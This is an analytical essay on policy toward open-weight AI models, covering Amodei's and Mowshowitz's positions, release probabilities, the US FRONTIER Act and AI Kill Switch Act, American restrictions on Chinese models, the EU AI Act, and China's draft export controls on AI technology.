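| Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous | Voluntary tests, with open models exempt |

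Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and help competition in at least some areas. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups. He also says testing must be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would be a victim too.

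The reply does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails the test. A closed model that turns out to be good at hacking can still be sold behind filters, as Fable was. Developers can't enforce filters on published weights, so if they couldn't remove the ability itself, they would not be able to publish the model. The same test would therefore be stricter for open models in practice. That is reasonable if they are more dangerous, but the letter's supporters are right to suspect that such a rule could ban open models above some level of ability.

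Alexander noticed the same gap. He called Anthropic's support for models without "dangerous capabilities" ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that open models already have them.

### Mowshowitz's stronger view

Mowshowitz, writing a few days after Amodei, repeated the January 2025 claim that frontier open weights are unsafe and "nothing can fix this". On this view, a test can give a developer reason not to publish, but it can't make publishing safe, because users can strip out any safeguards the developer adds. Mowshowitz accepts that someone might reasonably think an unsafe release is worthwhile, and that people can disagree about the capability level at which the danger starts. That level has turned out to be higher than Mowshowitz expected.

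Mowshowitz predicted that open models would probably match Mythos within a year. Defenders would have to fix enough flaws in time or live with the damage, and Mowshowitz expected some of both with each new generation. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos on one important test within about a month.

The claim is close to right for a frontier release today, though "nothing" is too strong for dangerous knowledge that a developer leaves out of the training data. Nobody has shown that such filtering works on a frontier model, and it can't correct a model's aims.

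Mowshowitz also quotes the policy adviser Dave Kasten, who doubts that the American security establishment would ever let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a nation state. If he is right, the remaining question is when open models will make such threats possible.

### If somebody else will publish anyway

Defenders of release have a strong practical argument even if they concede the danger. Attackers use the best model they can find, so the risk depends on the least cautious developer able to build a dangerous model. A company that keeps its model closed loses customers, and a rival may release the weights of an equally good one a few weeks later.

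Suppose ten labs can build a certain model and each has a 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If one of the ten firmly decides not to publish, the chance falls only to 87%, so its restraint achieves very little.

The argument is much weaker at the frontier, because few labs can build the best models. With three labs instead of ten, the chance of a release is 49%, and it falls to 36% if one lab firmly refuses. Labs also don't decide independently, because each release gives other companies a reason to publish. Within days of DeepSeek's success with R1, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness.

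The date of a release matters even when the release is certain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November, scored close to July's best closed models on ExploitBench, though the scores come from different testers. If an American lab had released the weights of one of those models in July, attackers would have had similar ability more than three months earlier, including during October's rush of newly disclosed flaws.

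If a lab publishes the weights of every frontier model as it comes out, the public can always download the strongest model that exists, instead of one several months behind. Withholding one model delays public access to its capabilities, and if the leading labs keep withholding their models, the gap lasts as long as they stay ahead. The gap is most valuable if defenders use the time, and if they don't, withholding mainly costs the company money.

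American laws can't stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing its weights, but they could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose unreleased weights would advance the open frontier most if released. China's laws matter most for the models people can download now.

### American tests and bills

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. On 4 August, White House officials told developers that open-weight models would not go through this review, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times (*Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*). Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*) focused on Chinese models and called the decision a setback for Amodei.

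Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American media, adds that the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check its definitions. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

The exemption has a limited effect, because a voluntary American programme could hardly compel a company in Beijing to take part. American and British officials had examined Kimi K3 in July without the programme. But the exemption could also let an American developer publish frontier weights without the review expected of its closed competitors.

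Two bills from late July would go further than the voluntary tests. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed it as pending in a House committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it treats releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification". The developer would not need permission to release the weights, but would have to post a public report with its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results before or at the time of release.

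The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, a suspension order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

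Such an order could stop a release before it happens. After a release, it would bind the developer, its affiliates, and people who knowingly act together with them. That group doesn't seem to include a stranger running a private copy.

Under the definition of catastrophic risk, a developer may discount information that the public can already get, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous information by showing that another company's open model already provides it. This would help stop each release from justifying the next.

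The bill's main weakness on open weights is its training-computation threshold. The Chinese models trained with the most computation used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is a fifth of the threshold, so the bill would not cover today's strongest open models. The text allows the regulator only to raise the threshold, although critics feared that a regulator could lower it to cover open models.

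Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same period. By Mowshowitz's account, it would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. It covers only models that a company hosts, so open weights are exempt. Mowshowitz supports the bill but finds it ironic that open models are exempt because nobody could comply with the requirement for them. Defenders of open models worry that Congress might later remove the exemption, which would effectively ban them.

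### American restrictions on Chinese models

American officials have repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. According to PPC Land's summary of a 20 July Axios report, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List in 2025. Listing them on this trade blacklist would largely have cut off American access. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harming innovation stopped both plans.

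Kimi K3 revived the debate, but by mid-October the government had neither blacklisted the labs nor banned the models, as Zhou reports. Two proposals before Congress would restrict official use:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and others, including versions that someone else has fine-tuned.

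These proposals address a different danger from the ones open weights pose to the public. The Manhattan Institute reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. It adds that there is no public evidence of a back door planted by the Chinese state. Keeping such a model out of a ministry makes sense, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading it.

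The November chip rule is closer to what Amodei asked for. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That much computing power is plenty to run an open model but far too little to train one at the frontier. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Thailand, where Moonshot had allegedly used restricted ones. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

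Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can't recover weights once they are public but can still work at the right points in the supply chain, most obviously chips. The effect will be slow, because Chinese labs keep the models and machines they already have.

Washington also wants more American open models. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting the leading labs cooperate on security without risking competition-law penalties if they agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk assessment. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones but safe enough to publish is narrow. That range will shrink if Chinese models keep improving.

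### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban open weights. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but it exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

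The largest Chinese training runs are above this line but well below the American bill's. Brooks complains that developers of open models face uncertain liability above such thresholds, with no clear way to comply. The complaint has some force, since a developer can test weights before publishing them but can do very little about a risk discovered in a private copy a year later. The Act's supporters could answer that this is a reason to be more careful before publishing. The Act would also be difficult to enforce against a company with no European offices while its weights remain on public download sites.

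### China's draft export controls

China may now be making the most important decisions about open weights. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China (2026).

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and gave the public a month to comment. A model would fall under the controls if it met any one of three tests:

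- training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had met the first test, while four, including Kimi K3, had met the second. Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code and training methods of such a model.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that other exports for open-source development would get automatic licences, which let them proceed once the company has registered. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) warns that the size limit could still hamper companies, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

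The commerce ministry justified the controls partly on the grounds that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to write malicious code, which is also one of the main arguments against open weights. For now, the ministry seems to care more about the influence that open models bring than about the risk of their misuse.

Registration began at once and will last until the final list takes effect. According to ChinaTalk, a question on the form about exports made without a contract may refer to open-source releases. If so, the government could learn of a major release before it happens and could later replace automatic approval with a real decision. No other government has that much influence over the strongest open models.

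The draft may encourage the releases it would later control. Anything already public is exempt, so a lab with a large model has a reason to publish it before the rules become final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the size limit, 19 days after the draft. The timing fits this incentive, but Moonshot may well have planned the date before the draft appeared.
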